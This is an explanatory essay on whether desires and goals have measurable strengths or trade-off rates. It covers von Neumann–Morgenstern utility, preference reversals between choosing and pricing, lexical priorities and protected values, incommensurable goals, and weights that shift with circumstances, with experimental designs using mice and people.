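The philosopher Joshua Gert argued in 2005 that it may often be wrong to suppose that one of two conflicting desires must be stronger than, weaker than or exactly as strong as the other. He suggests that many desires may need two values to describe their capacity to motivate, and that neither value is a strength. His argument doesn't depend on strengths being vague or hard to discover.

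In one possible model, each desire has a push, which is how much resistance it can overcome, and a hold, which is how much push a rival desire needs to overcome it. A person can act on one desire against another if the first desire's push is at least as great as the second's hold.

| Desire | Push | Hold |
|---|---|---|
| To help a stranger | 100 | 5 |
| To avoid a burn | 40 | 40 |
| To stay dry | 10 | 10 |

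This person might burn her hands to rescue a stranger, since the rescue has a weight of 100 and avoiding the burn only 40. But she might also leave a stranger without help to stay dry, since staying dry has a weight of 10 and helping only 5. Her desire to help neither consistently outweighs her desire to avoid a burn or to stay dry, nor is consistently outweighed by either. If that made it equal in strength to each of them, they would also have to be equal to each other, but she would always get wet to avoid a burn.

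An experimenter looking for her indifference point would find a wide range of hardships that she sometimes accepts in order to help and sometimes doesn't. A standard model would put a single number somewhere in that range and attribute the variation to noise. That would be right if her desire to help had a single strength that varied greatly from day to day. The experimenter could test this by asking about several hardships at the same moment. A person with two values might agree to be burnt for a stranger but refuse to get wet for one, which someone with a single fluctuating strength would never do.

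If Gert is right, researchers should report the range of stakes over which an agent could choose either option, as well as the middle of that range.

### What utility measures

Despite these doubts, there is a good argument that agents need something like weights. Suppose an agent has 20 goals, each of which it either achieves or doesn't. There are 1,048,576 possible outcomes, which form about 550 billion pairs. An agent that stored a preference for each pair would need room for all of them, while one that stored 20 weights could work out each preference as needed. In 2006 the philosopher John Pollock used this sort of reasoning to argue that it is psychologically realistic to believe in basic desires. The argument supports a compact rule, but the rule needn't use weights. An agent could instead rank its goals by importance and use each one only to choose between outcomes that tie on all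 the more important goals.

Economists have an exact method, published by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern in 1944, for deriving the strength of an agent's preferences from what it prefers. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a large enough set of facts about which things an agent prefers determines how much it prefers them. The facts must include preferences between gambles, because a ranking of cheese above nuts above seeds doesn't by itself show whether nuts are closer to cheese or to seeds.

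To find out, the experimenter gives cheese a utility of 1 and seeds a utility of 0, then offers the mouse a choice between nuts for certain and a gamble that pays cheese with probability p and seeds otherwise. If the mouse is indifferent when p is 0.7, nuts have a utility of 0.7, because:

p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 = 0.7

The utility of a gamble is the average utility of its prizes, weighted by their probabilities. Four conditions guarantee that such numbers exist. Given any two gambles, the mouse must prefer one or be indifferent. Its preferences must not be circular. If it prefers cheese to nuts, it must also prefer a 10% chance of cheese to a 10% chance of nuts when the remaining 90% is the same in both gambles (independence). And for any three outcomes, some gamble between the best and the worst must be as good as the middle one (continuity). The choice of 0 and 1 on the utility scale is arbitrary,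 like the numbers a thermometer uses for the freezing and boiling points of water.

These utilities measure how the mouse trades off chances of different outcomes. They don't necessarily measure how intensely it wants them. Suppose a mouse is indifferent between one gram of cheese and a 50% chance of four grams. If no cheese has a utility of 0 and four grams have a utility of 1, one gram has a utility of 0.5. The step from none to one gram is then as large as the step from one to four. At least two kinds of mouse would behave this way:

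| | Mouse that fills up | Mouse that dislikes risk |
|---|---|---|
| How much it wants 0, 1 and 4 grams | 0, 1, 2 | 0, 1, 4 |
| How it judges a gamble | By the average of these numbers | By the average of their square roots |
| Score for one gram | 1 | 1 |
| Score for a 50% chance of four grams | 1 | 1 |

The second mouse wants the last three grams three times as much as the first gram, but because it dislikes uncertainty, it would make the same choices as the first mouse in any gamble over cheese. In *Games and Decisions* (1957), Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa warned against comparing two differences in utility to infer that an agent prefers one change to another.

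The encyclopedia's description of the result as being about strength of desire therefore needs a qualification. A von Neumann–Morgenstern weight reliably predicts risky choices if the conditions hold. To interpret the weight as intensity of desire, an experimenter needs other evidence, such as how much effort the mouse makes for each amount when there is no risk, and has to assume that effort corresponds to intensity.

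### Choosing and pricing

If the strengths of goals lie on a single scale, different ways of asking about the same two outcomes will rank them in the same order. Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic showed in 1971 that people regularly violate this. They offered pairs of bets with almost the same average payoff, one with a high chance of a modest win and the other with a low chance of a large win.

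| | Chance of winning | Prize | Otherwise lose | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safer bet | 35 in 36 | $4 | $1 | $3.86 |
| Long shot | 11 in 36 | $16 | $1.50 | $3.85 |

Participants often chose the safer bet but asked for a higher price to sell the long shot. In one experiment, 127 of 173 people priced the long shot higher every time they chose the safer bet. If this were only carelessness, the opposite reversal should have been about as common, but it was rare.

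Economists suspected that the participants didn't have enough at stake. David Grether and Charles Plott repeated the experiment in 1979 with real payments and other controls, and the reversals remained.

Another reply is that the reversals may come from the method used to find a price. In a common procedure, the participant names the lowest price at which they would sell the bet. The experimenter then draws an offer at random and buys the bet if the offer is at least that high. This gives people a reason to name their true price if their preferences satisfy independence. Charles Holt in 1986, and Edi Karni and Zvi Safra in 1987, showed that people who violate independence might name other prices even if they rank the bets consistently. On this account, the reversals are evidence against the von Neumann–Morgenstern conditions but not against a stable order of preference.

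In a 1990 experiment that didn't depend on this procedure, Amos Tversky, Slovic and Daniel Kahneman attributed only about a tenth of the reversals to circular preferences. The most common cause was that people put too high a price on the long shot. One explanation is that a price is in dollars, so naming one draws attention to the dollar prize and away from the chance of winning it.

A small change in weights is enough to produce a reversal. Ignoring the losses, suppose a bet's appeal is:

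appeal = log(chance of winning) + b × log(prize)

If b is 0.8 when people choose, the safer bet has an appeal of 1.08 and the long shot 1.03. If b rises to 1 when they name a price, the appeals are 1.36 and 1.59. Increasing the weight of the prize relative to the chance of winning by a quarter is enough to make the long shot more appealing than the safer bet.

It is less clear which of the two weights is real. If pricing distorts a preference that choices reveal correctly, the experimenter can rely on choices. Slovic and others have argued instead that people often construct their preferences while answering, in which case each kind of question produces its own weight. Either way, an indifference point inferred from an agent's choices may not match the one it states, just as Claude Haiku 4.5's votes on the water tax didn't match the highest tax it named.

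### Goals that come before everything else

Some goals may have no trade-off rate because the agent won't give up any amount of them for another goal. For such an agent, the less important goal matters only when the options do equally well on the more important one. Philosophers and economists call this lexical or lexicographic priority because dictionaries order words the same way, using the second letter only when the first letters match.

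An absolute priority violates continuity. Suppose a mouse ranks cheese above an empty corridor and an empty corridor above meeting a cat. If avoiding the cat has absolute priority, the mouse will refuse any gamble with even a tiny chance of meeting the cat, however likely the cheese. No single scale of utility can represent these preferences. The experimenter would need one number for safety and another for cheese, and would compare the cheese numbers only when the safety numbers were tied.

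But a finite experiment can't distinguish this mouse from one with a very high trade-off rate. Suppose the experimenter offers up to 10 grams of cheese at an end where a cat appears on at least one trial in 1,000, and the mouse always chooses the empty end. An absolute priority would explain this behaviour, but so would any rate above 10,000 grams of cheese for each certain meeting with the cat, because 10/0.001 = 10,000. In general, any rate above the largest gain on offer divided by the smallest loss explains every refusal. Offering more cheese or less risk raises this limit, but it stays finite.

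Chance adds to the uncertainty, because even if the mouse refuses all of 100 identical offers, its true rate of acceptance could still be as high as 3%. Fitting a logit model doesn't help, because it gives no finite estimate for the weight of safety. The same was true of the weight of price when Gemini always chose the cheaper hotel room.

Several patterns would nevertheless favour one explanation over the other:

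- **Accepted trades.** If the mouse repeatedly takes the risk once the cheese is large enough, safety doesn't have absolute priority. One acceptance could be a slip, so the experimenter should repeat the offer.
- **Everyday risks.** If leaving the nest always brings a slightly higher risk of meeting a cat, a mouse that gives safety absolute priority would never go out for cheese it didn't need to survive. Most animals and people accept some risks of this kind.
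- **Time to refuse.** If a mouse weighs cheese against safety, its refusals should become slower as the amount of cheese gets closer to the point where it would accept. With an absolute priority, the amount shouldn't matter. Slower refusals could therefore reveal a trade-off before the mouse ever accepts one.
- **Ties.** A mouse with an absolute priority should start responding to cheese as soon as the two ends are exactly equally safe, and stop when the experimenter introduces the smallest difference it can detect.

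People often claim to have absolute priorities, values they would not trade for anything else, particularly money. Jonathan Baron and Mark Spranca (1997) called these protected values. Some people, for example, say nothing could justify causing the extinction of a species. Baron and Spranca found that people with protected values tended to see them as moral obligations, to be angry at the thought of violating them, and to care less about quantity, so that destroying a little seemed as wrong as destroying a lot.

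Indifference to quantity would be surprising if a protected value were simply a goal with infinite weight. Someone who gave infinite weight to the survival of species should care a great deal whether one species or ten will die out. Baron and Spranca suggested that protected values come from rules about what people may do, not from the importance of outcomes.

An experimenter can test whether a person treats a value as a weighted goal or as a rule by offering a choice in which sacrificing some of what is valued would save more of it. If destroying one species would save ten others, a person whose goal is to preserve species should do it, whatever the weight of that goal, while a person who follows a rule against destroying species should refuse. No weight on the number of surviving species would correctly describe the second person's behaviour.

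People may also claim to hold a value more firmly than they would in practice. Baron and Sarah Leshner found in 2000 that people were willing to override many protected values when the harm was small and unlikely enough, and that thinking of counterexamples made them less likely to claim that a value was absolute. A survey answer of "never" is therefore weak evidence of an infinite weight, though it is good evidence that any trade-off rate lies outside the range the person had in mind.

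### Goals that can't be compared

Two goals are incommensurable if no common scale measures them both. A standard argument that such cases exist starts from a hard choice, for example between careers in law and music. Somebody who has no preference between them might still have none if the law firm raised its salary by £1,000. But if the two careers had been equal, even a small improvement to one should have made it better than the other. So the careers were not equal, even though neither was better.

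For choices that an experimenter can repeat, this argument yields a test, though it requires many trials. When the mouse with a weight of 2 per gram of cheese and noise of 1 is indifferent between cheese and warmth, an extra 0.1 grams of cheese should raise its choices of cheese from 50% to 55%. An experimenter would need about 1,600 trials at each amount to have an 80% chance of detecting this difference. If the rate stayed at 50% after this increase and much larger ones, a single scale would be hard to defend. With only 100 trials, an unchanged rate would be weak evidence against it.

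People choose a career only a few times, so nobody can run this test on career choices, where incommensurability seems most plausible. An experimenter could vary the salary in imagined offers, but that would measure responses to descriptions, which may depend on how the question is asked. The experimenter should report the range of salaries over which the person remains undecided rather than force the answers into a precise rate.

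### Weights that change with the situation

Even where two goals have a trade-off rate, that rate may change. Baker points out that an advertisement can increase somebody's motivation to buy a CD that they will later want to return. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a different kind of change. Someone who wants a child called Cecilia to do well may be readier to help her when wide awake than when very sleepy. Plausibly, they care about her just as much when sleepy, but their desire is less effective at producing action.

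According to the encyclopedia, some theories can easily accept this. If a desire is a reward-based learning mechanism, or a group of tendencies to act, feel and think, its strength can stay constant while one of its effects varies. A theory that identifies strength with a single observable effect has more trouble accepting this.

An experimenter can partly separate the two kinds of change by measuring more than one ratio. Suppose a sleepy father will walk only half as far as usual to fetch his daughter a toy. If he will also walk only half as far for a meal or a newspaper, he probably minds effort more, and the ratios among his other goals haven't changed. If he will still walk the usual distance for the newspaper, the toy has lost weight relative to the newspaper. An experimenter who measured each goal only against effort, and on different days, couldn't tell these explanations apart.

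Some changes in a goal's weight are regular enough to include in a description of the goal. A mouse's interest in cheese depends on how recently it ate, so an experimenter can report the weight as a function of hours without food. If the weight also depended on the colour of the walls, the order of the trials and other details that make no difference to the outcomes, the list of conditions would grow until it contained no more information than the record of choices, and the claim that the goal has a weight would again be empty.

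Measuring a weight may also help to create it. Baker argues that a person's judgement about what they want most can sometimes make itself true. He compares this to a court deciding whether a ban on vehicles in a park covers skateboards. The law may have had no definite answer before, but once the judge rules, officials follow the ruling and it becomes part of the law. Likewise, someone with mixed feelings about having children may decide that they want them, and then think and act accordingly.

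If Baker is right, asking people to compare two goals before they choose could create a consistent trade-off rate that didn't exist earlier. An experimenter could test this by asking only a random half of the participants to compare the goals, then measuring how consistent each group's later choices are.
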